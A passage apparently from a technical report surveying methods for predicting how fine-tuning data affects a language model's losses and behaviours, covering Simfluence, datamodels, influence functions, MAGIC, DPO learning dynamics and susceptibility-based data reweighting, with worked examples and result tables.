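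With one example per batch and no penalty, the fit splits into a separate problem for each example. Each problem is to fit a straight line to the loss after each step on that example, plotted against the loss before it. The slope is A and the intercept is B. Two points determine a line, so each example must come up at least twice, and n examples need at least 2n steps. The two points must also have different starting losses. If the loss always starts at 100 and falls to 50, the data fit both halving the loss and subtracting 50. This is the requirement of persistent excitation again, and it applies to larger batches too.

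Guu and colleagues found 20n to 60n steps more than sufficient. Their set-up suggests that this range counts presentations of single examples rather than optimiser steps. The runs behind each fit presented every example about 51 times on two of the tasks and 20 times on another. Each optimiser step used four examples, so these runs took only about 13n and 5n optimiser steps.

The equation can't handle examples outside the pool it was fitted on. In a batch of four, an example with no effect has A = 0.25, so that four of them leave the loss unchanged. But the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, and the coefficients of an example that never appeared in the fit stay at zero. One such example in a batch would lower the predicted loss by about a quarter, whatever its real effect.

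### Accuracy on held-out runs

The experiments used two language models, a 3-billion-parameter T0 and a version of T5, on three standard language tasks. In RTE the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in COPA it picks the more plausible continuation, and in Winogrande it works out what a pronoun refers to. For RTE and COPA, each run made four passes over 64 training examples drawn at random from a pool of 100. Of the 32 runs in each setting, 20 were used for fitting, 2 were used for choosing λ, and 10 were held out.

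The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses, averaged over the held-out runs. "Additive only" fixes α at 1. IA3 is a parameter-efficient method, meaning it trains only a small number of parameters.

| Fine-tuning method and model | Task | Additive only | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA3, T0 | COPA | 0.786 | 0.886 |
| IA3, T0 | RTE | 0.543 | 0.887 |
| All weights, T0 | COPA | 0.278 | 0.628 |
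| All weights, T0 | RTE | 0.451 | 0.813 |
| All weights, T5 | COPA | 0.368 | 0.565 |
| All weights, T5 | RTE | 0.122 | 0.399 |
| All weights, T5 | Winogrande | 0.256 | 0.383 |

The main competing method was TracIn-CP, which estimates influence from gradients at saved checkpoints. With ten checkpoints and IA3, it reached 0.448 on COPA and 0.040 on RTE. TracIn-CP is also additive, so much of its disadvantage comes from estimating the loss changes instead of measuring them. On COPA, measuring the losses accounts for most of the improvement, and the multiplier accounts for the rest.

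The simulators were less accurate when training changed all the weights, and least accurate for T5. Guu and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the loss on one example is a poor summary of the model's state when billions of weights can change, but that wouldn't explain why T0 was easier to predict than T5. The predictions for some runs were also far off. For T0 on RTE with all weights trained, the mean squared error was 6.7, with a standard deviation of 14.8 across the held-out runs.

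These correlations compare test examples within a run, so a high value means that the simulator can predict which questions will end with a high loss. It doesn't mean that the simulator can predict which of two training sets would do more harm. The held-out runs also had training sets similar to those of the fitted runs, because two random draws of 64 examples from a pool of 100 share about 41.

### From losses to behaviour

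Guu and colleagues point out that the equation doesn't need gradients or weights, and that any metric could replace the loss. A developer could therefore use the log-odds of a behaviour, but measuring it would take much more computation. One pass through the model gives the exact loss on a test example, while estimating a behaviour rate takes hundreds of sampled answers. The 20 COPA runs contain 1,280 steps in total, so sampling 400 answers after each step would require 512,000 answers. Measuring less often reduces the number of answers but requires proportionally more runs. Sampling noise also enters the right-hand side of the equation through the previous measurement, which biases the fitted multiplier towards zero.

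Grouping the training examples by type would reduce the number of parameters to fit. Simfluence needs 2n parameters for every test example, but a developer who cares about one behaviour and five types of data would need only ten. The experiments don't show how well this would work, and grouping examples with different effects would introduce another source of error.

The equation cannot capture some effects, even with plenty of data. Guu and colleagues give the case of a model that learns from one example that Paris is in France and from another that France is in Europe. Together the two may teach it that Paris is in Europe, though neither does so alone. The loss on the question about Europe may not move until the second example arrives, so the equation misses the first example's contribution. The late drop in DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment poses a similar problem. The equation also leaves out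 the learning rate and the optimiser's state.

### Predicting only the end of the run

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, leave out the trajectory altogether. The experimenter trains many models on random subsets of a training set and records one output from each finished model. A regression then predicts that output from a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples were in the subset:

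output = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ xᵢ, where xᵢ = 1 if example i was included and 0 if not.

The weight θᵢ is the estimated influence of example i. Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with small image classifiers, which need so little compute that they can be trained hundreds of thousands of times.

A datamodel is what remains of Simfluence when every multiplier is 1. The final loss is then the starting loss plus one B for each time an example appeared, and if every included example appears equally often, this is the regression above. It has no way to represent order, because a subset has none. The two halving examples show what it does with redundancy:

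| Training set | Actual loss | Best datamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Neither example | 100 | 93.75 |
| Either one alone | 50 | 56.25 |
| Both | 25 | 18.75 |

Every prediction is off by 6.25. A datamodel that predicted the logarithm of the loss would be exact, because each example lowers the logarithm by 0.69 regardless of which other examples are in the set. Whether examples interact can therefore depend on the scale of measurement, which is one reason to try log-odds before adding interaction terms.

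The two methods also need different data. Each run gives a datamodel only one equation, so without a regularisation penalty, a pool of 100 examples takes at least 101 runs. Simfluence gets an equation from every step and was fitted with 20 runs. But a datamodel needs only the finished model, which suits a customer who can't get checkpoints. It would also require far less sampling for behaviour rates, since the experimenter samples answers only once per run.

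### Describing data by its features

Simfluence and datamodels treat training examples as arbitrary labels, so they can't say anything about a new one. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, address this with a simulator called GPTfluence, which computes the coefficients from the text. A pretrained text encoder, which stays frozen, converts training example i and the test example into vectors hᵢ and h′. Learned matrices W and U project these vectors, and an inner product gives the coefficient:

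Aᵢ = ⟨Wᵀhᵢ, Uᵀh′⟩.

A second pair of matrices gives Bᵢ in the same way. A single simulator can then cover every test example, and a new training example gets coefficients close to those of examples with similar vectors. GPTfluence also predicts each value from several previous values, each with its own multiplier, so it can use the curve's recent direction as well as its level.

Chai and colleagues tested their simulator on five language tasks, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. When they trained the largest model on a mixture of tasks with instructions, their simulator had a mean squared error of 0.066, compared with 0.933 for Simfluence, and a rank correlation of 0.981, compared with 0.880. When they trained on one task at a time, the advantage nearly disappeared: the error was 0.015, compared with 0.026 for Simfluence, and the correlation was 0.933, compared with 0.931.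 Their simulator differs from Simfluence in both its features and its memory, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

Chai and colleagues report that GPTfluence also generalises to unseen training data. It can only do so to the extent that its encoder places examples with similar effects close together, which is doubtful for side effects. A general text encoder may give secure and insecure code nearly the same embeddings, even though training on them has different side effects.

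The more recent *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole dataset at once and predicts only the final score. For each planned run, it computes 14 features of the dataset, such as its size, the share of near-duplicates and how improbable the text is under the original model. It then trains the model for 100 steps as a probe and records 10 more features, including how quickly and smoothly the loss falls and how large the gradients are. A set of decision trees fitted to earlier runs predicts the final score from all 24 features.

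They built the system on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held out 370 of them. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The target was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, averaged over three seeds. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of the probe's loss | 7.43 |
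| How improbable the original model finds the data | 6.58 |
| TuneAhead, dataset features only | 3.50 |
| TuneAhead, probe features only | 3.38 |
| Slope of the probe's loss curve | 3.33 |
| ProxyLM, which uses the scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
| TuneAhead, all features | 1.47 |

The reported share of explained variance implies that guessing the average score for every run would give an error of about 17 points. The scores were therefore very spread out, and even simple predictors could identify the runs that scored very badly. Still, an error of 1.47 points is small, and 95.1% of the predictions fell within 3 points of the true score. A developer who trained only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55% would have saved 58.4% of the compute and kept 94.5% of the runs that actually reached that score.

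The errors were larger for other models with fewer past runs. The error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B with 400 runs and 3.75 points for Qwen2-0.5B with 450 runs. ProxyLM's error on Qwen2-0.5B was only slightly higher, at 4.00 points. Luo and colleagues fitted a new predictor for each model, so these results don't show that a predictor fitted to one model works on another.

TuneAhead also isn't a black-box method, because the probe needs gradients and weights. The slope of the loss curve needs neither, and it did slightly better than all the other probe features without the dataset features, so a developer with only the loss curve could still usefully predict capability. Side effects are harder to predict, because a run can have a smooth loss curve and a good MMLU score and still make the model dishonest.

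The main reason to doubt the 1.47-point error is how Luo and colleagues chose the held-out runs. They generated the datasets from public sources such as Alpaca and Dolly by taking subsets, selecting subjects and adding up to 20% wrong labels, then split the runs at random. Most held-out datasets probably closely resembled some of the fitted ones, so the figure is best interpreted as the error on new variants of familiar data.

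### Language models as forecasters

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such relatives matter. Its benchmark contains 682 real training runs, including 150 fine-tuning runs from two projects, Marin and Open-R1. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run's curve and predicts eight later points. For each run, the forecaster's average error is divided by the error from repeating the last visible value. The forecaster's skill is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than repeating the last value, and a negative skill is worse.

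One simple predictor found the five past curves with the most similar beginnings and averaged their continuations. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, its skill was 0.85 when the past runs included others from the same sweep (a group of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate). Its skill fell to 0.57 without runs from the same sweep, and to 0.38 without any runs from the same source. TuneAhead uses different features, so its accuracy wouldn't fall by the same amount, but a random split is clearly a lenient test.

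The benchmark tested general language models as forecasters. Eleven models, none specially trained for the task, received the beginning of the curve along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. On fine-tuning runs, the best reached a skill of 0.63 to 0.65. The strongest conventional baseline, LC-PFN, reached 0.55. It is a neural network that was trained on synthetic curves and uses only the curve's numerical values. The difference was larger on reward curves from reinforcement learning, at 0.43 against 0.13. On runs that individual users had uploaded, often with sparse logs, the best language model reached only 0.31 and LC-PFN 0.07.

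Adding the settings, description and code to the curve raised the fine-tuning skill of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.06 but lowered that of Claude Opus 5 by 0.19, and neither 95% interval included zero. This is partly because Claude had less room to improve. From the curve alone, its mean errors were 0.018 on the Marin runs and 0.057 on the Open-R1 runs, compared with 0.031 and 0.078 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's error rose most on the Open-R1 runs, reaching 0.119, which is worse than the 0.108 from repeating the last value. Adding only the numerical settings raised it to 0.071, so most of the increase came with the description and code.

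The context seems to work as a hint about the kind of run. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's context with that of another run from the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error barely changed. A general hint is useful when the beginning of the curve is misleading, as it can be during warmup, when the learning rate is still rising and the loss may look flat. Otherwise the hint can move a forecast away from what the curve already shows. Claude's results on pretraining runs fit this account. Context cut Claude's error by 36% where warmup took up at least half of the visible curve and raised it by 32% elsewhere. Context reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error in both groups.

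So Claude probably relied too much on the description where the curve was more informative, and GPT-5.6 Sol combined the two more successfully. This is an inference, because the replacement test covered two GPT models but not Claude, and the warmup comparison covered pretraining but not fine-tuning.

Complete curves from related runs were more useful than descriptions. Zhao and colleagues searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three most similar to the target run, excluding runs from the same sweep, and added their curves to the prompt. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, while adding random runs cut it by only 3%. The benefit didn't require a language model. With the same three neighbours, FT-PFN, a numerical curve predictor, reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 129 newer runs, decision trees fitted to past runs scored 0.76, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6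 Sol both scored 0.74. For a developer with a good archive of runs, an ordinary regression may be enough.

Continuing a curve accurately is also easier than predicting how it would change under a different input, and system identification is meant for the second task. Zhao and colleagues tested this with pairs of runs that differed in their settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the first 20% of a curve, swapping in the other run's settings moved its forecast by only 14% of the actual gap between the two curves. Without any of the curve, the same swap moved the forecast by 106% of the gap, which is roughly the right size. With the beginning of the curve available, the model mostly extended it and made little use of the settings, and its forecasts matched settings to curves no better than chance.

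The forecasting models did better when the description stated a specific change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the visible portion of the run. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. But the change was the same in every pair, so this result is closer to one correct judgement than to 36. A comparable test for fine-tuning would describe several planned changes to the data, some harmful and some not, and compare the forecasts with behaviour rates measured after training.

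## Predicting the response from gradients

The predictors in the previous section learn from earlier training runs. A developer who can read the model's weights can also calculate the response from gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. With gradients, a single training run can yield an influence estimate for every example in the dataset. These estimates are very accurate for small changes to short runs, but much less reliable for long runs and large changes.

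### One training step

Suppose a model takes one step of plain gradient descent on the training example zᵢ, with learning rate η. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, the weights move by −ηgᵢ. Let g be the gradient of the loss L on a test example z. For a small move, the change in L is the inner product of g and the move, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries:

ΔL ≈ g · (−ηgᵢ) = −η g · gᵢ.

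The test loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones. This prediction uses only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so its error grows with the square of the step size.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at 0, and a test loss of ½(1 + a)² + ½(1 + b)². The loss starts at 1, with gradient (1, 1). Training example 1 has gradient (3, 0) and example 2 has gradient (0, 1). With η = 0.01, the formula predicts that a step on example 1 lowers the test loss by 0.03 and a step on example 2 lowers it by 0.01. The actual step on example 1 moves a to −0.03 and lowers the loss by 0.0296, close to the prediction. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts that the same step lowers the loss by 1.5, which would make it negative, but the loss actually falls by 0.375.

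The output can be something other than a loss on one example, such as the average log-probability of a fixed set of dishonest answers. A behaviour rate is harder because a judge's grade has no gradient, but the developer can estimate the rate's gradient with a method from reinforcement learning. They sample answers, multiply each answer's grade by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the results. If the behaviour is rare, most answers contribute nothing and the estimate is noisy. The experiments below mostly predict losses.

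### From one step to a whole run

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up the one-step predictions over every step that used zᵢ:

TracIn(zᵢ, z) = Σ ηₜ gₜ · gᵢ,ₜ,

where a positive score means that the example lowered the test loss. TracIn-CP, the method that Simfluence outperformed, approximates this sum from a few checkpoints. Guu and colleagues proved that such additive scores are a special case of Simfluence's equation.

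TracIn ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. Suppose the rest of the training data has the average loss 5a² + ½b², which curves ten times as sharply in a as in b. Each step on that data multiplies a by 1 − 10η and b by 1 − η. After 20 such steps with η = 0.01, 12% of an earlier move in a remains, compared with 82% of one in b. Example 1 then lowers the test loss by about 0.004 and example 2 by about 0.008, so TracIn ranks them in the wrong order. The 0.8 in the running example describes the same kind of fading, but a black-box predictor has to estimate it from measurements instead of calculating it from the curvature.

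Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a method called SGD-influence that includes the fading. If training had skipped zᵢ at step s, the final test loss would have changed by approximately

ηₛ gᵀ [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] gᵢ,

where the product runs over the later steps and Hₜ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature at step t. In the two-weight model, H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

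The influence function describes the long-run result instead. Give zᵢ a small extra weight ε in the training loss and train until the loss reaches its new minimum. The total gradient there is zero, so the move δ from the old minimum satisfies Hδ + εgᵢ = 0. This gives δ = −εH⁻¹gᵢ, and therefore

ΔL ≈ −ε gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

With ε = 0.01, the test loss falls by 0.01 × 3/10 = 0.003 for example 1 and by 0.01 × 1/1 = 0.01 for example 2. To predict the effect of removing one of n examples, the developer sets ε to −1/n. The fading steps add up to the inverse Hessian, because η(1 + (1 − 10η) + (1 − 10η)² + …) = 1/10. The long-run values in the running example came from the same kind of sum.

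The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so any practical version must approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

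The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops well before that. To find out how much this matters, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran this test on two leading methods, EK-FAC and TRAK. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, neither method predicted the losses better than chance.

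Their replacement, MAGIC, avoids both the assumption of convergence and the approximate Hessian. It gives each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example is removed. With the seed and data order fixed, the final test loss is a function f(w) of these weights. Each training step is a known calculation, so the chain rule can carry the derivative of f back through all of them, including the running averages in the Adam optimiser. The prediction is then

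f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ.

MAGIC's predictor has the same form as a datamodel, but a datamodel takes far more compute because it relies on black-box access. For 1,000 examples, fitting a datamodel without regularisation takes more than 1,000 training runs, while MAGIC takes three to five times the compute of one run. The comparison is slightly unfair to datamodels because they can average over seeds, whereas MAGIC's prediction applies to one particular run.

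MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one pass can also handle any weighted sum of outputs, so a developer who wants the average over a fixed set of prompts needs only one. Chen and colleagues also estimate many separate outputs using fewer passes than outputs, and tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

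The table compares the main tests against retraining. It includes *MathaMAGICal* (2026), in which Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

| Model | Change to the training data | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | Remove a random 1% | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9 | Remove a random 1% | Earlier methods | 0.25 |
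| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Remove a random 1% | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Remove a random 1% | Earlier methods | About 0 |
| 152M parameters, 100 steps | Remove random subsets | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86M parameters, full run | Remove random subsets | MAGIC with clipping | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Skip one example at one step | SGD-influence | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Skip one example at one step | AdamW-influence | 0.28 to 0.67 |

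The formula can predict less accurately if it assumes the wrong optimiser, as it did in the Llama results. Most developers train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its gradient. On the first step, Adam moves a weight by about η whatever the size of the gradient. In the two-weight model, examples 1 and 2 would each lower the test loss by about 0.01, whereas under plain gradient descent the effect of example 1 is three times that of example 2. Deng and colleagues rewrote the formula for AdamW, which roughly doubled the correlation at the lowest learning rate.

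Larger steps also made the predictions less accurate. For Llama, the corrected method had a correlation of 0.67 at a learning rate of 0.0000005, but 0.28 at 0.000006. The error also grew with the number of steps between the skipped example and the end of the run. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of this error that requires no retraining. On small image classifiers, the estimated and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer might be able to tell which predictions to distrust.

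Over a long training run, the derivative can grow too large for the computer to represent. In the 86-million-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained, it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed back through 30,518 steps. Compounded over the whole run, 0.4% per step is a factor of more than 10⁵², while an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can only hold values up to roughly 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Clipping the derivative made the scores finite, but they predicted the effect of removing data barely better than chance.

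Over 100 steps, by contrast, MAGIC was accurate at every stage of learning tested. The inner product of gradients at one checkpoint had a correlation near zero over the same steps, so this one-step formula isn't a substitute for following the whole calculation, even in short runs.

These methods suit fine-tuning because the runs are short and start from a trained model. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the response. A few hundred steps of earlier training were enough to make their runs smooth. The main gap is in model size, since the largest model in these retraining tests has about 2 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of the smallest model that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests.

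### Other seeds and larger changes

A developer usually wants to predict the next run, which will have a different seed. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the rankings were only −0.01 to 0.09. A block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to help in the next. Averages over types of data were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. This supports grouping examples by type in a black-box predictor too.

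Adding up individual scores doesn't reliably give the effect of removing a whole type of data. The helpful and harmful scores of worked examples nearly cancelled, so their sum suggested that removing the examples would do little. But when Lee and colleagues removed them for eight passes over the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 after they removed the same amount of random data, and 126 after they removed the arithmetic facts. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the share of removed data rises from 1% to 20%, even in the experiments where it works best. The derivative describes the response near the original dataset, and removing an entire type of data is a large change to that dataset.

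### How training on one answer changes the others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the one-step expansion to the probabilities of all possible answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out their formula for a single token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. After a small step on prompt x with target y, the log-probabilities of all tokens at another prompt x′ change by

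Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the push at the training prompt x. In ordinary fine-tuning it is the model's current probabilities minus the target, so it is large when the model gives the target a low probability. K contains the inner products between the gradients at the two prompts and determines how strongly the push carries over from x to x′. A keeps the probabilities at x′ summing to one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this carry-over explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning, where a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

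Their most surprising result is that running direct preference optimisation (DPO) for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely. DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. A model with three possible answers shows how this can happen. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one answer raises the scores of the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The table shows the result of one large step (η = 1).

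| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| After pushing down answer 3 | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down answer 1 | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |

Pushing down answer 3 halves the probability of answer 2, even though the step didn't target answer 2. Almost all the freed probability goes to answer 1, which was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect". If answer 2 is the preferred answer and its upward push is too weak to offset this, it becomes less likely overall. Pushing down the most likely answer doesn't cause this effect.

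Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports this pattern in real DPO runs. The model's confidence rose in a sequence built from its most likely tokens and fell in the other responses, including the preferred ones. This also helps explain why DPO tends to work better on answers the model has just generated, since the model rarely gives those a very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, also traces squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to whole sequences in reinforcement learning.

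The thesis describes a remedy that follows from the formula, which is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons with one trained by the standard method, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%. The remedy is risky if the rejected answers are harmful, because the model first learns to produce them.

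Squeezing can make the labels on preference data misleading for a black-box predictor. A predictor that treats each pair as training on the preferred answer may get the sign of the effect wrong, and the sign can change as training continues.

The formula covers one step. If K stayed constant, a developer could chain the steps and predict the whole run from the gradients at the start. This is a linearised model of fine-tuning, which is accurate only if the weights stay close to their starting values. Little direct evidence shows when real fine-tuning meets this condition. A straight-line forecast from the first gradients would probably have missed the late fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment.

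Recalculating the gradients during the run should help. Deng and colleagues used influence estimates to choose training data for an image classifier, looking a fixed number of steps ahead each time. Looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps worked best at 0.0001, so the right interval between recalculations seems to depend on the learning rate.

### Susceptibilities

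*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts susceptibilities from statistical physics to measure the response without following a training run. Susceptibilities use a probability distribution over weights near the trained model. The probability of a setting w with training loss L(w) is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) multiplied by a factor that keeps w close to the trained weights. Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the distribution favours low losses.

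Now replace a small share h of the training data with new data. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest, such as a test loss, and let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance on the right involves only the original distribution, so calculating it doesn't require training on the new data. The formula holds because the shift multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to normalisation. Values of w that suit the new data become more probable, and if they also tend to have a low φ, the average of φ falls.

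Suppose there are two equally likely settings. The first has φ = 1.0 and ΔL = −0.1, and the second has φ = 1.2 and ΔL = 0.1. The covariance is (−0.1 + 0.12)/2 = 0.01, so χ = −0.01. For a shift with nβh = 1, the formula predicts that the average of φ falls by 0.01, from 1.1 to 1.09. In the exact calculation, the first setting's probability rises to 55.0% and the average falls by 0.00997.

In a real network, Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance by sampling. They start from the trained weights, take many small training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the start, and record both losses along the way. This avoids having to invert the Hessian, which is a problem for neural networks because many directions in weight space are nearly flat. But the method assumes that ordinary training responds to data the same way the sampled distribution does, which is only a hypothesis.

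Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to study which parts of a 3-million-parameter language model respond to which kinds of text. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied a 15-million-parameter model that learned to generate grids in which the occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would teach this better. The researchers tested this by retraining, and models trained on more of these sparser grids learned the task faster.

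### Choosing data by inverting the response

With several outputs and many training examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. Up to a constant, a small change dh in the data mixture changes the outputs by dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse this relation. They specify the change they want in the outputs and calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it:

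dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for matrices that aren't square. In control engineering terms, this is using an identified model to choose the input.

Their first test used a 3-million-parameter language model and its induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and trained new models with different weights on those tokens, four models per setting. The circuit almost never formed when the weight was zero. When the weight was four, it formed earlier, and the models often had three of the attention heads involved instead of the usual one or two.

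The second test is closer to the problem of side effects. Small models learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by counting brackets, and only the omitted strings can distinguish the two rules. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples should favour each rule, added more of those examples, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

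On the original data, the models averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings. Adding examples meant to favour counting reduced this to 0.4%, while examples meant to favour nesting raised it to 50%. The added examples were consistent with both rules, so inspecting their labels would not have revealed the effect. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the second happened for a different reason than predicted. The added data should have made counting a more complex solution by the theory's measure, but it made nesting a simpler one instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

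In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores, and they often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this bias with Easy questions, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard questions, where the wrong answer does. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, reweighted the pairs to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained with five seeds. They also tried setting separate goals for 15 groups of questions. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

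| Test | 3 target losses | 15 target losses |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| Easy safety questions that deserve an answer | −44.1 | −1.7 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | −1.4 | −4.3 |

The first target reduced the bias but also made the reward model much more likely to prefer a refusal on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers traced most of this effect to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Restoring it to 1 shrank the drop on the harmless questions from 44.1 points to 13.3 without weakening the improvement on Hard questions. The three target losses pooled all subjects, so nothing in the target protected the safety questions.

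The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the predicted response than for its size. The changes in the pairs' weights were large, and in the first version 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that changes this large are outside the range where the linear theory is guaranteed to hold. They chose the target and strength of the intervention by retraining with several settings and comparing the scores, including those on RewardBench 2, so that benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

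Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Reusing the resulting weights for other models, with no new calculation, raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A customer fine-tuning a closed model could try weights calculated on an open one, though the Llama result suggests the benefit may be small unless the two models are closely related.

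## Choosing model order and detecting nonlinearity

A customer without access to gradients has to choose a black-box predictor's model order, which is the number of past values or hidden state variables it uses, and check whether linear equations are good enough.

### Too few states or too many

A predictor with too few states underfits, so its errors follow a pattern that more data won't remove, while one with too many overfits because its extra parameters fit noise. The running example has order 1, since only the latest value of y matters. GPTfluence has a higher order because it uses several previous values.

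One-step prediction error can be low even when a model has the wrong order or omits a nonlinearity, because each prediction starts from the latest measurement, and repeating that measurement works well when the curve changes slowly. A developer planning a run has no measurements from it yet, so the relevant error is the one from simulating whole held-out runs from the start.

A developer with too few runs to hold any out can use an information criterion instead. For p parameters fitted to n measurements, with L̂ the highest likelihood the predictor can reach, the two standard ones are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian (BIC):

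AIC = 2p − 2 ln L̂

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L̂

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. If the errors are normally distributed, −2 ln L̂ equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. A second state adds two parameters, a gain and a fading rate. With 40 measurements, adding it lowers AIC if the RSS falls by more than 9.5%, and lowers BIC if the RSS falls by more than 16.8%. Both formulas assume independent errors, but measurements from one run share a seed, so 40 of them contain less information than 40 independent measurements would.

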